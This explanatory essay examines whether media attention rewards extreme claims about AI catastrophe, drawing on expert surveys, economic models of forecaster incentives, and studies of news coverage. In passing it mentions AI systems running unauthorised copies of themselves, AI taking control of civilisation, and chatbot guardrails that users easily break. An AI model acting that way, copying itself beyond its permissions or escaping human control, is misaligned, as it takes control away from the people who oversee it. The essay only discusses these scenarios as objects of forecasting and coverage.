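# Whether media attention rewards extreme claims about AI catastrophe

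## The charge that attention favours AI alarm

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Some AI researchers have warned of this for years, and in 2026 the argument reached the general news. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes a debate that intensified after several AI executives endorsed slower development and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as irresponsible conduct by his employer and its competitors. Participants often state a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause such an outcome.

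Critics say that books, podcasts, news outlets and social media reward the most extreme warnings about AI, so most people hear mainly from the loudest pessimists. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that fear mongering is an easy way to get attention, and that some speakers who were praised for mild warnings went on to make stronger ones. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that journalists favour doomsday stories because readers prefer them, and seldom explain which movements and donors are behind the warnings. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in a 2024 essay for Asterisk magazine that Nieman Lab republished, writes that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often draw more readers.

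Lee's essay supports the charge less than it may seem to. He was writing about technology reporting in general, not AI catastrophe. He also puts much of the responsibility on the audience; Talking Biz News' *The problem with tech journalism* quotes his view that tech journalism is mostly what consumers want. Pixel Envy's *Tech Journalism Has the Same Faults as Other Beats* reproduces his explanation for the growing negativity of the coverage, which is that Google, Facebook and Uber became giants, and reporters write about giants mostly when they do something wrong.

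Alarm here means a public claim that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, whether or not the claim is true. Dismissal means a confident public claim that the risk is negligible or imaginary. It does not include working through the arguments and arriving at a low probability. If attention favours extreme claims as such, dismissal should benefit from it as well as alarm, so a critic who looks only at alarm has tested only half of the idea.

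### Four links

The charge is a chain of four claims.

1. Extreme claims about AI get more reach than moderate ones. Reach is the number of people a claim gets in front of, and views, sales, downloads and article counts are the usual measures.
2. Reach pays, in money, status or influence.
3. The reward changes who speaks, or what speakers say.
4. That change alters what people believe.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. An extreme post may get no more views than a careful post from an equally famous account, in which case any extra attention came from the author's fame. A claim may reach millions of people and earn its author nothing, or cost them a job. The rewards may go to people who would have said the same things without them. And an audience may watch a frightening film without changing its opinions. A count of clicks on a headline is therefore evidence only about reach.

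Ng is the most specific of the critics about who gains from alarm. He writes that companies which train large models have pushed governments to place burdens on their competitors, including those who publish their models openly. He says some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger of their product to attract investors, reasoning that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He adds that firms and legislators can pose as rescuers, and that new rules create customers for businesses that sell help with compliance. CityNews quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, who thinks doomsday arguments help the leading AI companies recruit certain kinds of people.

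Much of this could happen without a large audience. A company can lobby against its rivals in private, and a recruiter needs to impress a few hundred engineers at most. Even if Ng is right about every incentive on his list, that would show that alarm benefits the people who raise it, but not that the benefit comes from media attention. He also offers his own observations and no data. To his credit, he says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he prefers to argue about policies.

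### Negative, extreme and confident

Discussions of media incentives tend to run together three properties of a statement. A negative statement is about something bad. An extreme statement lies far from the middle of informed opinion, and it can do so in either direction. A confident statement leaves little room for doubt. Here are three invented statements about AI, each with only one of the properties:

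- Negative: "AI will probably cost some translators part of their income over the next few years."
- Extreme: "It's only a hunch, but I think AI will have put an end to ageing by 2035."
- Confident: "There is no doubt whatsoever that programmers will still be using AI in five years."

"AI will kill everyone, and no honest person doubts it" is negative, extreme and confident. But a claim can be negative and extreme without being confident, as when a speaker says that extinction is 60% likely but that they are very unsure of that number.

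If an experiment finds that readers prefer bad news, it follows that a gloomy moderate will get more reach than a cheerful one, but not that a p(doom) of 90% will get more reach than one of 10%, since both are bad news.

Public debate may differ from opinion among researchers most sharply in how confident people are. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish on AI, found few confident optimists or pessimists in its 2023 survey. Of the participants, 68% thought that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

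### Selection and adaptation

Rewards can change a public debate through selection or adaptation. Selection changes whom the public hears, while each speaker's views stay the same. Adaptation changes what speakers say or come to believe.

Media attention can favour alarming claims even when everyone making them is sincere. Suppose ten researchers have p(doom)s ranging from 1% to 90%. A podcast producer sees that the episode with the 90% guest got the most downloads, invites that guest back and looks for others like them. Listeners now hear very high numbers week after week. None of the ten researchers has lied, exaggerated or changed their mind, and the producer may have no opinion about AI.

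A series of interviews from 2026 shows how easily a sample can mislead even if everyone in it is sincere. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly a half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade concedes the group is not representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts rather than through clicks, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

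Adaptation, of which Ng's escalating speakers would be an example, need not involve lying either, because people can talk themselves into a stronger view. Researchers can look for it in how one person's statements change over the years. Selection doesn't change what any individual says, so they can detect it only by comparing the people the public hears with the wider group they come from.

### What AI researchers answer

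The usual source for that wider group is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 under Katja Grace. Grace's team collected the answers for the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026.

The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In one general question, the team asked how likely future AI progress is to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three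 versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the likelihood at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The spread of answers matters as much as the median. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, while the top quarter ranged from 25% to 100%. These high answers raise the mean to almost twice the median, so a writer who wants a more frightening figure can cite the mean without saying anything false.

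Earlier rounds gave lower medians. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, replied in 2016, and that their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one of the 2023 questions, which was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

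The median doubled between 2023 and the end of 2024, but opinion probably moved less than that suggests. AI Impacts reported that in 2023 between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more across the questions on extremely bad outcomes. A year later, the share was 51%. If most people answer in round numbers, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as that share passes half. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

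By these figures, Nanda's "at least 10%" starts at the median of the field, though the number sounds absurd to him, and Irving's 50% is well inside the top quarter. How extreme a low estimate looks depends heavily on the scale. In percentage points, an estimate of 0.1% is only about ten points from the median, while an estimate of 92% is 82 points away. In odds, they are about equally far from the median, each differing from it by a factor of a little over 100. Anyone who measures extremity only in percentage points will therefore find extreme pessimists but hardly ever an extreme optimist.

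Non-response may make the baseline less reliable for this use. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that only 15% of the researchers had replied to the 2023 survey, and that those who don't worry about AI may never have opened it. The team compared participation across groups and found that most replied at similar rates, which is reassuring but gives less evidence about whether otherwise similar researchers differed in attitude. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace maintains that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's robustness. For the 2024 round, the team says its sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team took its addresses.

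An audience survey at Harvard University shows how large an effect self-selection can have. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who came to an event on the subject answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before it began, giving a mean of 50.5% and a median in the 40% to 60% band. Self-selection is not the only difference, since the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered bands instead of free numbers, and asked more than two years later. Still, the gap between 5% and roughly 50% is a reason to be cautious about any poll of people who chose to attend.

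Wording also affects the answers. In 2023, three of four differently phrased questions on extinction-level outcomes had a median of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%. The effect on forecasts of timing is much larger. In the 2024 round, the researchers' date for a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the team asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, and Portfolio notes that the team cannot fully account for the 56-year gap. The catastrophe question also combines extinction with lasting disempowerment, but public accounts tend to omit the disempowerment. Gizmodo's headline, *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, mentions only extinction.

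Smaller and newer polls show the same disagreement, although their numbers are not comparable with those of AI Impacts. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give an estimate. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which 9.7% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be extremely negative and 48.5% expected it to be fairly or very good.

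Coverage can also be compared with researchers' priorities, which give a different picture from their probability estimates. In the 2024 round, 83% of researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, while 46% saw it in a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A newspaper could therefore quote the survey's probabilities correctly and still misrepresent what researchers worry about most by giving too much space to extinction.

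None of this settles whether the alarming claims are true. The median marks the middle of opinion among researchers, and Gizmodo quotes the 2023 team's caution that expert predictions are not a "reliable guide to objective truth". A speaker who gives 90% is extreme by this measure but may be right. A warning can also be true even if it made its author famous or sold newspapers. Portfolio's reading of the survey goes against the charge, since it attributes the current wave of news to years of measurable uncertainty among experts rather than mere media panic. If attention does reward extreme claims, hearing a claim often is weaker evidence that many informed people believe it. How much weaker depends on how strong the four links turn out to be.

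## How selection for extreme forecasts works

Selection requires nothing more than experts who disagree and an audience that hears some of them more often than others. To see how far it can go, sort the experts into groups by the probability they give. Each group has an attention weight, which is the reach that a claim from that group gets compared with a moderate claim from a similar speaker. The group's share of what the public hears is then:

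share heard = (share of experts × attention weight) ÷ (the sum of that product over all groups)

A claim with a weight of 10 gets ten times the reach of a moderate claim. Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them leaves every share unchanged. If the weights are equal, the public hears each view in proportion to the share of experts who hold it.

### An invented example

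Suppose 100 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Ten say 0%, 35 say 1%, 35 say 10%, 15 say 30% and five say 90%. These numbers are invented, but their median of 10% matches the median in the latest AI Impacts survey. Their mean is about 13%.

If alarming forecasts attract more airtime, the experts at 90% might get a weight of 10, those at 30% a weight of 2, and everyone else a weight of 1. Multiplying the number of experts in each group by the group's weight gives 10, 35, 35, 30 and 50, which add up to 160. The five most alarmed experts get 50/160 of the airtime, or 31%. If confident dismissal also attracts more airtime, so that the ten experts at 0% get a weight of 10 too, the total rises to 250.

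| Stated probability | Share of experts | Airtime if only alarm pays | Airtime if both ends pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6% | 40% |
| 1% | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| 10% | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| 30% | 15% | 19% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% | 31% | 20% |
| Mean | 13% | 36% | 23% |
| Median | 10% | between 10% and 30% | 1% |

When media attention rewards only alarming forecasts, the mean forecast that the public hears is almost three times the experts' mean, through selection alone. When it rewards both extremes, the effects partly cancel and the heard mean falls back to 23%. However, the experts at the two extremes, who make up 15% of the total, now get 60% of the airtime, while the 70 experts who say 1% or 10% get 28%. The heard median drops to 1%, a tenth of the experts' median.

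The cancelling is only partial because 0% is 13 points below the experts' mean and 90% is 77 points above it, so a minute of airtime for a 90% forecast moves the mean about six times as far as a minute for a 0% forecast. Giving the experts at 0% a weight of about 30 would make up for this and return the heard mean to 13%, the same as the experts' mean. But the two ends would then have 78% of the airtime, and the heard median would be 0%. Averaging the probabilities in the coverage would not reveal this distortion.

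The weights of 2 and 10 are guesses, and measuring the real ones would require separating the attention a claim attracts from the attention its speaker's fame attracts. The formula also describes a departure from expert opinion, not from the truth, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that subject experts have often forecast poorly. The formula treats each weight as fixed, but a lone person predicting catastrophe probably gets more attention than one of fifty people predicting it.

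### Forecasters who want publicity

Economists have studied how publicity affects forecasts in their own profession, where people publish numbers every year and the outcome is soon known. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who have the same information and expectations but publish different numbers. Some users of these forecasts follow them closely, while occasional users go to whichever forecaster did best last time.

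In the working-paper version, Laster and colleagues ask why firms pay people to publish forecasts that differ from the average of published forecasts, which anyone can look up and which is more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster. They propose that employers value both accuracy and publicity. In their model, a forecaster's wage is a fixed sum, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error, plus a bonus for publicity. The publicity is worth a fixed amount, P, shared only among those who named the correct value.

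If employers care only about accuracy, every forecaster predicts the expected value, but if they care only about publicity, forecasts spread out in proportion to the probability of each outcome. Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth will be 2% with probability one half, and 1% or 3% with probability one quarter each, and that those who forecast correctly split a publicity prize P equally. If all of them forecast 2%, each can expect half of P divided by 100, or 0.005P. One who switches to 3% has a one in four chance of keeping the whole prize, for an expected 0.25P. Others switch to 1% or 3% until 50 forecast 2%, 25 forecast 1% and 25 forecast 3%, when each can expect 0.01P.

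For employers who want both, Laster and colleagues derive the number of forecasters at each value x, measured from the mean:

n(x) = P·f(x) ÷ (k + r·x²)

Here f(x) is the probability of x, r is the importance of accuracy relative to publicity, and k is a constant that makes the numbers add up to the size of the profession. When r is larger, forecasters choose predictions closer to the middle. Where industries differ in r, those that care most about publicity make the most extreme forecasts.

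This kind of publicity does limited damage to the profession as a whole. If high and low outcomes are equally likely, the average forecast stays unbiased, because when forecasters crowd onto one side, others gain more by taking the opposite side. The spread of forecasts also never exceeds the real spread of possible outcomes. An audience that hears every forecaster gets a sound average, even though individual forecasters misstate what they expect. But nothing in the model prevents an editor from inviting only the most extreme forecasters, and an audience that hears only them does not get a sound average.

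To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth for the coming year, which 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* over two decades. They sorted the firms by industry. Independent forecasters, for whom a mention in the press is free advertising, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which forecast mainly for their own planning, differed by 0.37 points. A firm's industry explained 10% of the variation in how far forecasts lay from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in direction, so the independents made more extreme forecasts without being consistently more pessimistic or optimistic. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

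Laster and colleagues describe their evidence for strategic behaviour as necessarily indirect, since they observed what forecasters published, not what they privately expected. People with unusual views may be more likely to leave a bank and set up on their own, which would be selection, whereas the model describes adaptation. Ordinary misjudgment could also produce some of the scatter. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* shows that individuals revise their forecasts too strongly, including those who do not call themselves professionals and presumably have less to gain from being quoted.

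The working paper also contains an idea closer to the charge about AI, which Laster and colleagues call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the desktop card file in which journalists kept their contacts. A forecaster may benefit from an extreme view whether or not it comes true, because reporters and decision makers want to hear the range of opinion and know whom to call for the pessimistic end. A forecaster can exploit this by becoming known as a permanent optimist or pessimist. In the main model, by contrast, an unconventional forecaster has to be right at least occasionally. Laster and colleagues suggest that data could distinguish the two, because Rolodex forecasters would err consistently on one side, but they do not run that test.

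### Contests and reputations

Forecasters in the Laster model all have the same information, so one who predicts a recession need not think one is likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, instead consider forecasters who each have some private information. They find that in a winner-take-all contest, forecasts are "excessively differentiated".

Suppose everyone knows that growth averages 2%, and one forecaster has private data pointing to 4%. An honest forecast would combine the two and come out at perhaps 3%. But most rivals are near 2%, so the forecaster might enter 3.5%, giving up a little accuracy to get further away from them. The forecaster is exaggerating a sincere belief. Similarly, in a debate about AI, a researcher might privately think catastrophe is 30% likely and say 50% on television, or think it is 2% likely and say zero.

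Ottaviani and Sørensen's other theory points the opposite way. Forecasters may care less about winning than about convincing clients that they are well informed. If clients expect honesty, forecasters move their forecasts towards what everybody expected beforehand. If clients know that forecasters are trying to impress them, the forecasts become vague but don't lean in either direction. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives and straightforward bias in one framework.

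The contest theory probably fits a podcast guest better, and the reputation theory a junior academic who needs the approval of senior colleagues. If so, when both hold the same unusual opinion, the guest will overstate it and the academic will understate it, so a profession's public silence doesn't prove that its members are unworried. The contest theory assumes rules that everyone knows in advance, and both theories assume an outcome that is eventually observed. A talk show about human extinction has neither, so the theories apply to it only by analogy.

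Growth forecasts are also single values, while a p(doom) is a probability. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler covered probabilities in a 2007 paper. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, they conclude that forecasters who want to beat one another will rationally state extreme probabilities and accept a worse absolute score. For example, suppose everyone thinks an event is 30% likely and says so. Someone who instead says 29% beats them all if the event doesn't happen, which is the more likely result. A rival can then say 28%, and so on. Someone else may prefer to say 100%, which wins less often but has fewer rivals making the same forecast.

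### When the bold forecast comes true

These theories are about forecasters who know what they are doing, while *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) is about those who don't. Denrell and Fang argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event is likely to be a sign of poor forecasting ability, measured by average accuracy over many forecasts.

A hypothetical group of 100 economists has 90 careful members and ten excitable ones. In any given year, 2% of the careful economists and half of the excitable ones predict a crash. When a crash comes, about seven economists will have predicted it, and five of them will be excitable. A newspaper that profiles the economists who predicted the crash will therefore mostly profile people who predict one about every other year. This result depends on crashes being hard to foresee. If half of the careful economists could spot the signs,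 45 of the 50 correct forecasters would be careful, and a correct forecast would be a good reason to listen to someone.

Denrell and Fang tested the argument in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. Keohane (2011) explains in *That guy who called the big one?* that they used survey predictions by roughly 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record on extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The analyst with the most successes, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the other experts, according to Denrell (2013) in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Sung Won Sohn, the chief executive of a financial company, raised his forecasts for growth and inflation after a jeans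 maker told him that it could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He was right and ranked first for 2005, after placing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two preceding rounds.

The data cover only three years of one survey, and part of the result is nearly automatic, because a person who makes many extreme forecasts will have both more hits and more misses. The finding is best read as a warning about habitually making extreme forecasts. In the interview, Denrell goes further and says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, but these data can't establish that. He limits the claim to fields where luck plays a large part, and contrasts them with the 100-metre race, where an unskilled outsider will never win.

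The reason for the bold forecasts is also uncertain. Denrell says he and Fang chose the *Wall Street Journal* survey because its participants, unlike sports pundits on television, had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But Laster and colleagues cite the same survey as one that gave forecasters an incentive to be bold, because the *Journal* rewarded the most accurate forecaster with an article. If they are right, some of the apparent poor judgment may have been a sensible bid for publicity. This makes little difference to the audience, because the forecasts were equally bad either way.

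Whatever makes a forecaster bold, the rewards for being right once can encourage more bold forecasts. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang warns that people who don't understand the effect may end up giving forecaster-of-the-year awards to a succession of cranks. Keohane gives the example of Nouriel Roubini, an economist who warned the International Monetary Fund in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession, and who became famous when both happened. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March 2009 he expected the S&P 500 share index to fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115. Keohane chose these misses to make a point, so they don't measure Roubini's overall accuracy, but they do show that the attention he received after 2007 was based on one forecast and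 extended to his others.

The broadest evidence on fame comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, a book by the psychologist and political scientist Philip Tetlock. By Keohane's account, Tetlock analysed more than 80,000 political predictions that experts had made over two decades, and found that they did about as well as chance. The more in demand an expert was, the bolder and less accurate the predictions were.

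The experts' style of thought affected their accuracy more than their expertise did. Tetlock divided them into hedgehogs, who have strong convictions and a focused view of the world, and foxes, who are cautious and readily change their minds. Mother Jones (2009) reports that the foxes were clearly more accurate, whether or not they knew the subject well, but that they do not give great sound-bites. If producers choose guests for their sound-bites, that would explain why the more famous experts were less accurate. Other explanations are also possible. Keohane suggests that success may make people overconfident, in which case the famous experts used to be better forecasters.

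According to *Building a better forecast*, Tetlock believes that forecasts can improve and calls his position "skeptical meliorism", though some readers take him to have shown that all forecasting is worthless. His results also don't support the idea that fame favours pessimists in particular, since a hedgehog can be just as certain that everything will be fine.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

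In all of this work, someone compares the forecast with the outcome. Economists' rewards start with that comparison, but human extinction would leave no one to make it, so the analogy with economists fails.

Statisticians have studied a related problem, in which the public checks forecasts only after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that always predicting calamity then becomes a worthwhile strategy. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster, the ideal forecaster, knew as much about each outcome as anyone could. Another, the extremist, added 2.5 to the ideal forecast every time. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 1.35 and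 the extremist's was 1.16, so a newspaper that looked only at those cases would have judged the extremist more accurate.

With extinction the filter works the other way, because people can check the forecasts only if extinction has not happened. Suppose the true probability of extinction by some date is 10%, and three speakers say 0%, 10% and 90%. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Averaged over both outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, the scores are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.73, so the accurate speaker does best. But anyone alive to do the scoring will see 0, 0.01 and 0.81, so the speaker who said 0% will appear to be the most accurate.

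People who dismiss the risk therefore appear to be right every year until a catastrophe happens. If the risk were 1% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one. Surviving that long is evidence against the most extreme forecasts, because at a risk of 50% a year the chance of doing so would be about one in a million, though philosophers disagree about how much survivors may infer from their own survival. But survival is little help in distinguishing no risk from a small one, and many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk somewhere in that range.

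In the Laster model, publicity goes to the forecaster who turns out to be right. Nobody could collect that reward for correctly predicting extinction, so a forecaster who cared only about that kind of publicity would never predict it. People who do predict extinction either believe it or are rewarded in some other way, most plausibly when they make the prediction, as in the Rolodex hypothesis. If media attention rewards alarm about AI, then, it must do so before anyone knows who was right, without the check that keeps economists' average forecast unbiased.

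People who dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe can get credit for being right, but the credit may be small, because another year without a catastrophe is not news. Being right protects their reputations. Those who predict catastrophe lose all chance of credit for being right only if it kills everyone. Existential risk also includes a permanent loss of human control, which would leave people alive to remember who had warned them, and a lesser disaster would vindicate some of the alarm in front of a large audience.

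Much of what speakers on both sides say can still be scored. If people are alive on 1 January 2031, a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030 will have been wrong. This gives alarmed speakers a reason to avoid dates, because years without a catastrophe can't disprove a p(doom) of 90% with no date attached. Interim predictions are more informative because they test the reasoning behind a view about extinction, provided that the speaker explained the connection beforehand. For example, an alarmed speaker may say that AI systems will be running unauthorised copies of themselves by a certain year, and a dismissive one may say that no AI will do a programmer's job before 2040.

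One spectacular success should not count for much, for the reasons Denrell and Fang give. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted, and never by what happened. For a commentator on AI, that means collecting everything they called 90% likely and counting how much of it came true. If six of 20 such predictions came true, the events they called 90% likely have so far happened about 30% of the time, even if one of the six made them famous. Listeners can use this record, among other things, to decide how far to discount a loud claim. The same count works for confident claims about what AI would not do.

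## How much news coverage is about extinction

If editors favour extreme forecasts, warnings of extinction should be common in the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed coverage of AI dangers on English-language news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk, 7.24% mentioned an existential one.

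### From a million links to 16,312 articles

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, for 41 terms such as "artificial intelligence", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and found links to about 1.2 million articles. They kept the 163,314 links from national news outlets whose political leaning had been rated by the website Media Bias Fact Check, and could download the text of 42,853 of those articles. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise each negative effect in one sentence, which produced 47,731 sentences from 16,312 articles.

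GPT-4o also sorted the sentences into about 30 categories, which the researchers merged into 12 broader ones. They reported the share of articles for each of the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that human coders found.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
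| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several harms. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risks did.

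The 7.24% is a share of only the articles that reported some harm. It amounts to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of the 42,853 that the researchers downloaded. Their search for AI news was broad, with terms that included "virtual reality", "driverless car" and "weapons system". A review of a virtual reality headset is unlikely to discuss human extinction, so a narrower search would probably have given a higher share.

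On the other hand, an article needed only one sentence about existential risk to count. A long report on chatbots in schools that mentions extinction in its last paragraph counts as much as a front-page essay on the end of humanity. The method also doesn't record the author's opinion of the risk. The 1,180 articles may well include columns that ridicule the extinction scenario, so the figure can't be read as the share of articles that raise alarm.

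### How accurate the coding was

To check GPT-4o's labels, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summary sentences by hand. The usual measure for such a comparison is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that were right) with recall (the share of true cases it found). A perfect score is 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.60 across all categories, which Allaham and colleagues call suboptimal. Some of its worst results were on harmless statements. The researchers judged that 97 sentences described no real harm, and GPT-4o labelled only five of them that way.

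The model did much better on existential risk, with an F1 score of 0.84. It found 36 of the 38 sentences that human coders had put in that category but added about 12 that didn't belong, so it overcounted by roughly a quarter. If it made the same error throughout, the true share of articles would be nearer 6% than 7%. But 38 sentences is a small sample. Existential risks also made up 3.6% of the sentences that humans coded and 3.5% of all the sentences that the model coded, which suggests that the error was not large.

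The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper's appendix, define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI and problems of fairness, which is nearly the same as the definition of the ethics category. This could be an error in the printed version only. If GPT-4o did receive that definition, it seems to have classified cases by the category's name instead. Its labels matched the human coders' in 36 of 38 cases, which would be very unlikely if it had followed the definition.

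The missing articles are a bigger problem. About three-quarters of the links led to paywalls, registration pages or pages that no longer existed. Newspapers that charge for access, including some of the most influential, are therefore likely to be underrepresented. If they write about extinction more often than free sites do, 7.24% is too low. If the missing articles reported harms as often as the others but mentioned extinction twice as often, the overall share would be a little under 13%, still far below the shares for jobs, deception, and privacy and other legal matters. The true share could also be lower than 7.24%, because the data don't show which type of outlet mentions extinction more often.

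### Left-wing and right-wing outlets

Outlets that Media Bias Fact Check rates as right-biased mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for those it rates as left-biased. Left-biased outlets mentioned environmental risks more often, in 2.4% of articles compared with 0.7%. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-biased outlets mentioned existential risks, the highest share for any region and political leaning. However, Allaham and colleagues note that such outlets were barely present in their Oceanian sample, and three articles out of 13 would produce that percentage.

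Counting articles by category can also hide differences in what outlets write about within a category. In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a different scheme, with a single category for failures and limitations of AI systems. In this category, American outlets on the left wrote about weak and unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT whose guardrails users can easily break, while those on the right wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilisation. Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with quoted examples but don't report how many articles fit it, so it is best treated as an unmeasured observation. If it is correct, readers on the left and right could see the same amount of AI safety coverage and worry about different things.

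### Tone before and after ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI coverage was mostly favourable. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote as director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviews the research. He cites a 2018 study of British media, led by J. Scott Brennen, which found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Researchers in Canada found that reporters treated AI more as business news than as science and seldom included critics' views. Saba Rebecca Brause and others reviewed 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. Nielsen thinks repeating what companies say about their own products is a more common fault than running articles about killer robots, illustrated with stills from the *Terminator*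 films.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, looked closely at 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, newspapers that many other studies miss because of paywalls. The articles date from the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Benefits dominated in 46% of them and drawbacks in 37%. The most common complaint, found in over half of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. About 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and usually only when someone was criticising them as hype.

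News coverage of AI increased sharply after ChatGPT's launch, and its tone became darker. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. They come from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

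Ryazanov and colleagues used software to label words in the articles by the type of situation they describe. The word "warned", for example, belongs to a "warning" frame. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames. Two people also read 400 of the sentences that contained danger frames. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of sentences before the launch and 64% after it, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

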